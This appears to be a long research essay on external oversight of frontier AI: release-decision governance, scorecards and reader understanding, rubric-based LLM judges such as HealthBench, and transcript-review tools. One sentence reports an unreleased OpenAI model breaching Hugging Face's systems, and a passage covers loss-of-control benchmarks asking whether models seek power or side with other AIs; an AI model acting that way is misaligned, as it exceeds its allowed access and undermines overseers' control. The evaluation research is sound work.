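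| | Who decides on release | Who outside the company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Independent reviewers, whom the company must use in some cases |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a release needs deeper testing |
| EU Code | The company, which reports to the AI Office | Independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and the AI Office |

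Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But the policy requires Anthropic to use them only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the judgement that most needs an outside check determines whether that check is required. The policy wouldn't have required METR's review of Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had placed the model below the threshold.

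Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The company also promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns.

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the company, which a voluntary reviewer can't do. But it needs its own experts to use those powers well. An official who receives a report like Anthropic's has to know enough about surveys to ask what the lowest possible answer was.

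The most recent decisions suggest that judgement is becoming more important. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, again placed it below the threshold for automated research, on the grounds that it fell short of very good human researchers. OpenAI had to judge whether its model Astra reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations. After gathering more evidence, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached it.

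Both companies had inconclusive evidence at first and took some precautions before settling the question. OpenAI publicly warned that Astra might have crossed the threshold, while Anthropic said Opus 4.6 had not but prepared the extra report anyway. A framework can make such caution less dependent on the people in charge by stating in advance what the company must do when it can't rule out a danger.

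OpenAI's framework may soon require more explicit arguments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It adds that OpenAI's internal advisory group "may" review these decisions and a board committee may oversee them, so it is unclear how often anyone outside the team that made the argument will test it.

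## Do scorecards reduce their readers' understanding?

Outsiders need to understand an AI system to test its developer's safety argument, but they often have little more than a summary to learn from. Nguyen argues that such summaries leave out whatever only insiders can interpret. Readers can still learn something from an incomplete summary, so researchers have to test readers to find out what they learn.

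A reader who understands a system should be able to do the four things in this table. The example is agent B, the invented customer-service agent that passed 90 of 100 tasks. Suppose its two wrong refunds went to customers who kept asking.

| Ability | Question for the reader | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict failures | Which new requests will it get wrong? | Refund requests from persistent customers |
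| Explain a result | Why did it pay the two refunds? | It refused at first, then gave in |
| Notice missing evidence | What has nobody tested? | Customers who push harder or for longer |
| Know when to ask for more | Would you let it handle refunds now? | Not before seeing more refund transcripts |

Whether a scorecard reduces understanding also depends on what information the reader would have had without it. Someone who sees "90%" knows more about agent B than someone who has seen nothing, and less than someone who has talked to a reviewer. It's harder to guess whether they would know more than someone who had all 100 transcripts but only an hour to read them.

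### What a single number does

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with almost 3,800 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people did this for 40 dates. The researchers gave some of them a figure for the model's accuracy on earlier data (60%, 70%, 90% or 95%) and gave the others no figure. Everyone saw the same model predictions. People who were told 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest.

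After 20 dates, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. The accuracy stated beforehand still affected how often people followed the model, but much less. It explained about 6% of the variation in switching before this feedback and 1.4% afterwards. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

A reader can sometimes reasonably keep relying on a scorecard's accuracy figure when new results fall below it. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a large earlier test can outweigh 20 new cases. But it will get 11 or fewer right in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20, so a reader who sees that result should stop believing the 90% figure.

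Seeing a model perform poorly did not always stop its stated accuracy from influencing people. In the second experiment, participants heard that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, but the stated figure had no detectable effect after they had seen the model get 55% right. In the third experiment, people who had heard 90% still followed the model more than people who had heard 50%, even after seeing the same 55% result.

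These experiments measured trust, but a person can trust a model the right amount without knowing which dates it will get wrong. A year later, *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence on whether information about a model's performance is useful, or to whom.

### Does it help to describe the failures?

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people something closer to a reviewer's findings. Each of the 225 participants classified 30 hotel reviews (as genuine or fake), satellite images or birds. A third of them worked alone. Another third saw a model's answers and were told it was 90% accurate. The rest saw the same answers and accuracy figure, plus a warning whenever an item belonged to one of two groups on which the model did badly. The warning gave the model's accuracy on that kind of item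 or the classes it tended to confuse.

The researchers had scripted the model's answers. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in the other, for a total of 22 out of 30, or 73%.

On the reviews and the birds, but not the satellite images, people who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. But they were not clearly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who had only the 90% figure. Each group had only 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

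The descriptions clearly helped more than the figure alone on only one group of items, which involved two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the figure trusted the model's wrong answers and did worse on these items than people who had no model. Those who also saw the description avoided this mistake.

The hotel reviews show that people may not know how to use a description. Each review was either genuine or fake, so reversing the answers of a model that is right only 20% of the time would give the right answer 80% of the time. Someone who followed the model on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on the ten flagged ones would have got 26 of 30 right. Participants in every condition averaged fewer than 22, the score they would have got by always copying the model. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people didn't know whether to override the model even when they knew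 it was probably wrong.

The descriptions were also on the screen when people needed them, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone learned to predict failures without them. Some people may have learned to do this by using the model. One participant who had only the 90% figure noticed that the model usually recognised the main type of bird but confused the subtypes, which was its actual weakness.

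### Summaries of language models

Overseeing an AI agent is much harder than classifying birds, and there is less research on people who read scorecards for language models. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed computer scientists about leaderboards because there was little evidence on how researchers interpret them in everyday work.

Other researchers have tried to make better summaries. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers, vary substantially with the type of prompt. Its interface lets readers change which prompts count and see how the ranking changes. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, replaced scores with written summaries of what a model does well and badly. They assessed whether the summaries were accurate, clear and able to distinguish one model from another. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland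 and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, propose "nutrition labels" that summarise how AI models affect their users.

A summary can be accurate and clear and still leave its reader unable to predict what a model will do in a new situation. To find out whether a summary has this problem, researchers would have to ask its readers for predictions and check them against what the model does.

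### A dashboard for the EU Code of Practice

A dashboard released in September 2026 lets readers question the grades it displays. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the dashboard, which was built to grade AI models and companies on the four systemic risks in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

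The grades come from 1,188 items in 19 public benchmarks. Models may have seen the published items in training, so the researchers don't count answers to the original versions. They reword or reframe each item in four ways and also place it in a simulated work setting, with documents and an earlier conversation. Fixed rules or two LLM judges score the model's answers. The software averages these scores, where higher means safer, and converts the averages to grades on a 15-step scale from F− to A+.

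Readers can choose between an average and a worst-case score. The average counts every new version of an item, while the worst-case score counts only the version on which the model did worst. If a model scores 100 in the simulated setting and on three of four rewordings, but 0 on the fourth, its average for that item is 87.5 and its worst-case score is 0. The average is that high because the simulated setting counts as much as the four rewordings together.

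This choice can separate models that look identical on average:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was about 15 to 37 points lower than the average. Some of this drop would occur even in a model with no particular weakness. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each of five versions of a question would average 95, but its worst-case score would be about 77 (0.95⁵). Some rewordings also changed what the question tested. When a person checked a sample, 83% of the new versions still tested the same harm, but only half of the 16 reworded manipulation items did.

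Readers can also decide how much a model's capability should count against it, since a more capable model could do more damage. If s is the safety score, c the capability score and w the weight on capability, the result is:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, and another has a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 10. With no weight on capability, the first leads 80 to 60. With a weight of 0.5, the second leads 73 to 63.

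Readers can learn a lot by opening a grade to see the benchmarks behind it. In the worst-case view, Google's models get a B− (60.9) for weapons, which is the average of 97.2 on one benchmark and 24.6 on another that tests requests for more specific help. The loss-of-control grade relies on a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems. Anthropic's B+ for loss of control is therefore very weak evidence of what its models would do as agents.

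Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then say how far they agreed with 13 statements. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score represents, but only ten agreed that they understood what it does not represent. Twelve said they could tell a missing measurement from a poor result. Twelve also agreed that the dashboard made clear that one overall score can't establish that a company is safe.

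The gap between 20 and 10 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But the researchers recruited whoever was easy to reach and had no comparison group using another format.

The survey also recorded only what people thought they understood, as Emmerson and colleagues stress. People can be confident and wrong, like the developers in METR's trial who thought AI had made them faster. Someone who admits they don't know a score's limits may be more likely to ask for more evidence. A test of understanding would use questions with right answers, such as how many benchmarks the loss-of-control grade relies on.

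### When a summary is better than detail

Non-specialists may learn more from a good summary than from a long report. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Participants read about two hypothetical supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. They read a short card about one system and a full report, with similar content in more detail, about the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system.

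Two of the researchers rated the emails without knowing which format the writer had used. Emails written with the card scored 3.33 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.12 for the report. All three groups did better and took less time with the card. Compliance experts, for example, needed about seven and a half minutes with the card and ten with the report.

Emails scored higher for making a clear recommendation and using specific arguments about risks, benefits, data and safeguards. The card set these out under separate headings, so it may have helped people find arguments to repeat. An email could get full marks whether it supported or opposed the system, so a high rating doesn't mean the writer made the right decision or could predict a failure. One developer said the card was "a little simple" and might leave out part of the big picture.

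Extra detail can also make people worse at finding mistakes. Cabrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors in which people who could see how a model worked were less able to detect its errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that decision-makers usually have enough technical detail but often still need the "gist", a simple account of value and risk that they can act on. The paper introduces FRAME, a forum that plans to observe how people use AI systems in realistic conditions and turn the results into indicators for managers. The paper's claim about the gist relies on earlier research into how experts communicate with lay people. That research makes it plausible that overseers would benefit from a gist, but it didn't test people reading AI evaluations.

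The argument also doesn't support giving people a bare score. Schwartz and Waters complain that a figure such as an "11% hallucination rate" rarely comes with an explanation of what the 11% refers to, for whom, and under what conditions. The gist of agent B might be that it handles most requests well but pays large refunds to customers who insist. That is short enough for any scorecard, but someone has to read the transcripts to write it.

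### Columbia: a doubt lost in a briefing

An expert's summary can also hide the most important fact. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the shuttle's left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessed the possible damage and presented their findings to NASA managers on slides. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

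The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised these slides in its 2003 report, which included an analysis of one of them by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. That slide's title suggested that the engineers' method tended to overestimate damage to the shuttle's tiles. Only the last lines mentioned that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used in the tests, so the tests were a poor guide to this impact. The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that the crew's lives were at risk. It also found that explanations and supporting information were lost as reports moved up the organisation.

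The Columbia case shows that a summary can obscure a decisive doubt even when the doubt is written on the page. One case can't show how often this happens, because nobody examines the briefings before successful flights as closely. It also can't show that a full technical paper would have saved the crew, because managers already tended to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem and didn't pursue the engineers' requests for images of the wing.

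The engineers had also written the slides themselves, in words, so the case is as much a warning about expert summaries as about scorecards. A benchmark summary could have the same flaw, with a reassuring result in the heading and a note at the bottom that the test was much easier than the real job.

### An experiment on adding or replacing

None of the studies above compares safety boards that get a scorecard along with a reviewer's report to boards that get only the scorecard. Bogucka and colleagues compared a short written account with a long one, and Cabrera and colleagues tested descriptions that appeared item by item.

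To compare them directly, researchers could run several AI agents on a few hundred tasks and prepare different materials from the same transcripts. They would then randomly assign readers to one of five groups, all with the same amount of time:

| Group | What readers receive |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A description of the agent's job |
| Scorecard | The job description and the scores |
| Expert | The job description and an expert's written account |
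| Both | The job description, the scores and the expert's account |
| Transcripts | The job description and the full transcripts |

Each reader would then see 40 new tasks that the agent had already attempted and estimate the chance that it failed each one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a similar method, in which participants predicted how an AI would classify a series of data points. They received feedback during training but not during the test.

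A standard way to mark such estimates is the Brier score, the average squared gap between each estimate pᵢ and the result oᵢ, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent failed half of the 40 tasks and readers know this. A reader who can't tell which tasks the agent was more likely to fail would answer 50% every time and score 0.25. A reader who knows that the agent gives in to persistent customers might answer 80% for the 20 tasks with a persistent customer and 20% for the rest. If the agent failed 16 of the first 20 and 4 of the others, that reader would score 0.16.

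The same experiment could test the other parts of understanding. The researchers could ask readers to explain what they think causes the failures. They could leave one kind of task, such as refunds, out of the materials to see who notices. They could also let readers spend part of their payment on extra transcripts before deciding whether to approve the agent, and see whether readers buy them when the evidence is weak.

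Comparing the "both" group with the "expert" group would show the effect of adding a scorecard to expert interpretation. If readers with both did worse, the scores would be distracting them. Comparing the "scorecard" group with the "expert" group would show the effect of replacing expert interpretation with a scorecard. If readers with only the scores did as well, critics of scorecards would be wrong about this kind of reader and system.

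The study would need about 80 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between them, assuming readers predict about 60% of the outcomes correctly and their underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. It would also need several experts to write the accounts, or the result might depend on one person's writing skill. The readers should include people who sit on safety boards, since members of the public may find different things useful.

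Even a large experiment couldn't show whether organisations stop paying for expert reviews once they have a scorecard. Researchers would have to follow real safety boards before and after they adopt a scorecard, and count how often members still ask to see transcripts.

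## Can expert judgement be written down and automated?

A safety board that stopped paying for expert reviews would lose less if the experts' judgement had already been written down as criteria that software could apply. Evaluators now try to do this by writing rubrics for LLM judges. Experts still decide what counts towards the score, but the LLM grades the answers.

### From verdicts to a rubric

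Suppose an airline wants to automate its reviews of customer-service agents. Several experts first judge the same 200 conversations separately. An interviewer then asks for their reasons, one conversation at a time, because people often can't state general rules for what they do. One expert says an agent was wrong to pay a refund it had already refused twice. The interviewer asks what would have changed the verdict, and the expert says new evidence from the customer. The airline can now write the criterion that an agent shouldn't reverse a refusal unless the customer provides new evidence.

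An LLM judge applies the finished criteria, and the airline compares the judge's verdicts with expert verdicts on conversations that were not used to write the rubric. A disagreement may mean that a criterion is vague, that the judge misread the conversation or that the expert was inconsistent. After each revision, the airline needs new conversations for the comparison, or it will fit the rubric to the ones it has already tested.

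Some of the experts who test a rubric should not have helped write it, because the people who wrote a criterion already know what they meant by it. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* describes a rubric for AI in health care. The investigators themselves formed the expert panel that tried out the rubric and gave feedback on it, so their experience can't show whether outsiders would apply it in the same way.

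### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders can agree often simply because both pass almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90:

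| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 85 | 5 |
| First grader fails | 5 | 5 |

By chance, the two graders would both pass 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The second grader failed only five of the ten items the first failed, which matters a great deal if the overseer needs to find the failures. If each grader had passed half the items, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

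Many studies of LLM judges report F1 instead. For a single category, such as "fail", it is:

F1 = 2a / (2a + b)

where a is the number of items that both graders put in the category and b is the number that only one of them did. In the example, F1 is 0.94 for passes and 0.50 for failures. Their plain average, called macro-F1, is 0.72. A lazy grader who passed everything would agree with the first grader on 90 items but have a macro-F1 of only 0.47 and a kappa of 0. Two medical benchmarks, *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), use macro-F1 for this reason.

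### Judging how AI reports the news

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) wrote down and automated expert judgement of AI answers about the news. Most of them work at Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from expert standards. They interviewed senior practitioners about particular AI answers, turned the recurring reasons into written standards, and had other experts use these standards to label a set of examples. They then adjusted an LLM judge until it reproduced the labels, without changing the standards to suit it.

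One judge sorts each source that an answer cites into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags outlets under state control. A formula written by the expert panel combines these labels into a score from 0 to 100. Another judge follows a flowchart to decide whether an answer is approximately neutral. The standard depends on the request, so an answer that argues for one side counts as neutral if the user asked for that argument.

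Two experts who hadn't written the source standards labelled new examples, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Goldfarb and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and set a minimum of 0.67. They scored the judge against the settled labels using F1 and aimed for a score above 0.70.

| Standard | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge against settled labels (F1) |
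|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different measures, so they can't show whether the judge agrees with experts as closely as experts agree with each other. The F1 figures also give more weight to common categories. Weighting the categories equally lowers the figure for source type to 0.75, so the judge was less accurate on some of the rarer types.

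Experts' agreement on political lean fell below the minimum. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that having three categories makes agreement harder, but the experts agreed much more on source type, which has six. More likely, people with relevant skill see political lean differently, and an automated judge trained on the labels they settled on will appear more certain than they were.

To find out what the experts had added, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to design their own ways of grading sources. Agreement with the experts on which sources were bad, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for the expert-guided judge, 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. But the coding agents had only a brief task description and one round of revision, with no expert labels. Nobody had told them that the experts counted commercial or state-controlled sources as bad. The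 gap may therefore come from the lack of a one-page definition of a bad source, and it doesn't show that interviews are the only way to get that definition. Even the expert-guided judge had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts when comparing whole answers by the quality of their sources.

### HealthBench and the doctors behind it

OpenAI released a much larger rubric-based benchmark, HealthBench, in May 2025. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it has 5,000 health conversations and that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports a total of 48,562 criteria.

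Each criterion carries points, which are positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for an error. The score for one conversation is:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

In an invented example, a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric awards 10 points for saying when to seek urgent care, 6 for asking the child's age and weight, and 4 for plain language. It deducts 8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that explains when to seek care in plain language scores 14/20, or 0.70. If it also recommends aspirin, it scores 6/20, or 0.30.

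GPT-4.1 does the grading. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI found the model's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as much as doctors' grades agreed with each other.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) later repeated this kind of check with newer graders, using 79 of the conversations adapted to Japanese health care. Two doctors agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both graded, for a kappa of 0.51. A group that included doctors then settled the final labels. All nine LLM graders matched those labels more closely than the two doctors matched each other, with F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851 against 0.756.

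The graders' higher score doesn't show that they were better than the doctors, because the doctors were compared with each other and the graders with the settled labels. Each criterion is either met or not met, so whenever two doctors disagreed, one of them matched the final label. If the group never overturned a verdict that both doctors shared, the average doctor matched the final labels about 88% of the time (the 75.6% of verdicts on which they agreed, plus half of the remaining 24.4%). This removes the graders' apparent lead, although it overstates the doctors' accuracy because their own verdicts helped set the labels.

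*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets out a fairer comparison. Three senior physicians who didn't write the rubrics grade the same answers, and the researchers compare each physician's grades with the shared verdict of the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides. The automated grader passes if its macro-F1 is at least as high as the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval includes their average. The second criterion is flawed because a smaller test gives a wider interval, which makes it easier to pass.

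Hisada and colleagues also found that some of the original criteria were wrong. One deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine. Others were right only for a particular country. In a chest-pain case, a translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 AI answers met it. After doctors changed the criterion to require the Japanese number, 48 did. The translated and adapted rubrics still ranked the 18 models similarly, so a buyer who looked only at the ranking wouldn't have noticed the faults.

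### Errors that no criterion covers

If the answer about the child's fever recommended ten times the right dose of paracetamol, it would still score 0.70, because no criterion mentions the dose. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *When Rubrics Fail*. They had a model insert one error, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study, into each of a set of another model's answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

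The most common result on all three benchmarks was that the score didn't change. HealthBench scored the original answer higher about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half, where chance would give 50%. HealthBench Professional, which is based on clinicians' questions and has only about two criteria for each, was close to chance. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that clinicians most clearly considered important and rubrics were least likely to catch. Ties were still the most common result on HealthBench when other models graded the answers, so a better judge wouldn't solve the problem.

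These figures show that a judge can agree with doctors on every written criterion and still miss a dangerous answer. They don't measure how many real mistakes go unnoticed, because the inserted errors may differ from those that models make on their own.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, adding a criterion for each known type of error, caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments, but the grader also flagged genuine studies that were too recent to be in its training data. The second was to break an answer into claims and search for evidence on each one. This found about 78% of the errors the rubric had missed, but it also raised doubts about 55% of the unaltered answers, and nobody checked how many of those doubts were justified.

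### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect gaps in any rubric, such as a failure to mention wrong doses, because people work out some of their criteria only by looking at outputs. In the study, nine developers with experience of language models evaluated a model that extracted names of people, places and other entities from 100 tweets. They used a tool that suggested criteria, collected their grades and looked for automated checks that matched those grades.

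Some developers added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Two developers first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. Another remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it," about whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet said "#Nike".

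This is circular because people need criteria to grade outputs but find their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria beforehand, and suspect that they may never settle, just as courts keep meeting new cases. A study of nine people can't establish that. Each session lasted about an hour, and most participants worked on an assigned task, so they may have had no firm view of what a good answer looked like. Experienced doctors may start with more settled criteria.

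Later work suggests that criteria can become fairly stable after people have revised them against examples. The experts who labelled news sources for Goldfarb and colleagues hadn't written the standards, yet they agreed well on the type of source. In the Japanese study, doctors reviewed another specialist's criteria while grading an AI answer, which is when drift should appear. For 6.4% of the criteria, at least one of the two reviewers wanted a change. But the reviewers saw only one answer to each question, so they had little chance to see new kinds of failure.

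Drift is therefore a stronger objection to a rubric that experts write once, without seeing outputs, than to one they revise. A new model can restart the process, because its answers may be good or bad in ways that earlier models' answers weren't.

### What matching a consensus leaves out

High agreement between raters shows that they apply the criteria in the same way, but the criteria may still be wrong. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of prescribing for kidney disease, the lead researcher wrote the rules, the cases and the correct answers, and a second rater applied the rules. The paper acknowledges that agreement between the two can't show whether the rules are right.

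A single label also hides how divided the experts were. Goldfarb and colleagues send deep disagreements between reasonable experts to a larger group and, if that group can't resolve them, take a majority vote. A five-to-four verdict then gets the same label as a unanimous one, and the judge learns to mark the minority's answer as an error, even if the minority has the better argument. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this loss and plan to label contested cases as contested.

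In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 cases into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement with the settled answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93 on a version of kappa that counts bigger disagreements more heavily. Five of the 11 language models matched or exceeded the clinicians' combined figure of 0.52. Several models confused the lowest level with the highest, which none of the clinicians did.

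Adding more LLM judges may make the consensus look firmer than it is. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* reports that physicians agreed with each other 55.9% of the time on questions of medical ethics, while language models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time. A panel of three models could therefore be unanimous on a question that doctors disagree about.

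Matching experts becomes a worse target once a system surpasses them. If expert labels are wrong on 10% of items, a perfect system agrees with them only 90% of the time and scores lower than one that copies their mistakes. HealthBench may already be near this point in some areas. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on it than doctors who answered without AI. The models may have given better advice, or they may have written fuller answers that met more of the criteria, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

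In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen recommends testing, wherever possible, whether an AI's output does its job, for example by timing code that is supposed to run faster. A hospital could similarly check an AI diagnosis against later test results. Such checks replace expert opinion with an outcome, but they take time and don't work for questions such as whether an answer about the news is neutral.

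Developers can also train a model to score well on a rubric. Most positive criteria give points for including something, so longer answers tend to score higher. But each extra claim may be wrong in a way that no criterion covers. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factual. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test questions secret, which prevents memorisation, but they publish their standards, so developers can still train models to satisfy the wording of those standards.

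### Keeping the rubric up to date

Defenders of rubrics answer that a rubric only needs to be better than the realistic alternative. No expert will read most AI outputs, and experts who read them without a procedure are often inconsistent. Goldfarb and colleagues take the research on mechanical prediction to mean that expertise is most reliable when people turn it into explicit steps. Their source judge resembles the formula in the Hodgkin's disease study, which combined features that doctors had coded. But in the source judge, a model also codes the features, so someone has to keep checking it.

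They also reply that experts can update a rubric. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of their test questions fixed, so that results stay comparable over time, and to replace the rest as the news changes. But new questions alone won't reveal a missing criterion if the judge still grades the answers by the old standards.

Medical rubrics need new criteria whenever guidelines change, and the Japanese study suggests that updating them could take fairly little work. A language model drafted the changes, and specialists accepted its version of 81% of the criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. The model tended to add detail. Doctors had to remove duplicates, split criteria that combined two requirements, and decide how many points each was worth.

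Updating a rubric makes old and new scores hard to compare. Huyen describes a team whose application's score rises from 90% to 92% in a month. The team can't tell whether the application improved or someone changed the judge's instructions. An evaluator who keeps the old outputs can regrade them with the new rubric and the same judge.

Experts' time is scarce, so it matters what they read. Sanchez and Yu (2026) discuss this problem in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* for methods that explain how AI models reach their outputs. They suggest concentrating blind expert review on high-risk groups and cases close to a decision boundary. Borderline cases help clarify a vague criterion, but they are a poor place to look for an unknown kind of failure, because an answer with a dangerous dose may pass the rubric easily.

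Experts should therefore also judge a random sample of answers that passed, assessing each one as a whole before they see the rubric or the score. If they read 200 such answers and reject 12, the rubric is missing serious faults in about 6% of the answers it passes, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. Their reasons for rejecting those 12 are the first candidates for new criteria.

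## How review tools can support sensemaking

An expert can read 200 short medical answers, but the transcript of a single run by an AI agent can fill hundreds of pages. Developers have therefore built tools that search transcripts, label what happens in them and link the labels to the text. For oversight, it matters whether these tools help people explain a system's behaviour more accurately, since they could make people faster or more confident without making them right more often.

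### Two accounts of sensemaking

In 2005 Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card described the work of intelligence analysts, whom they had studied, as two connected loops. In one, analysts search for information, discard most of it and keep the rest as evidence. In the other, they organise the evidence into an explanation and test it. Evidence can suggest an explanation, and a doubtful explanation sends the analyst back to searching. In *Evalet*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw on this account to design a tool for reviewing AI outputs.

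Suppose a reviewer suspects that agent B, the invented customer-service agent, pays refunds to customers who keep asking. To test this, the reviewer needs other conversations with persistent customers, including those in which the agent refused. If finding each one takes half an hour, the reviewer will probably stop after a few. A good tool therefore helps reviewers quickly find the evidence for and against an explanation.

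In a different account, Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied firefighters, and his colleagues argue that people fit data to a frame, such as a story, a diagnosis or a mental map, and that the frame also affects which data they notice. When something doesn't fit, people may explain it away, question the frame or replace it. A reviewer who thinks agent B confuses cents with dollars will look closely at the amounts and may skip the customer's third request for money. If the database correctly listed the amount in dollars for one of the wrong refunds, the reviewer could dismiss that case as a fluke or start to doubt the explanation.

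On Klein's account, a reviewer with the wrong frame could use faster search to collect more support for a mistake. The tool should therefore also make it easy to see cases that don't fit the reviewer's frame and to compare rival explanations. The tool's labels matter too, because they give the reviewer a frame that someone else chose.

### From a question to a checked result

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026), Dubois, Zorer and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations set out a procedure for reviewing transcripts. Scanners, which can be simple programs or language models, handle much of the review, but people still have to read the transcripts at several points.

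| Step | Work | What a person needs to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | State the question and learn how the test works | Task instructions and scoring rules |
| 2. Prepare the logs | Remove incomplete runs and standardise formats | Little |
| 3. Explore | Look for patterns by hand and with software | A sample of transcripts, some in full |
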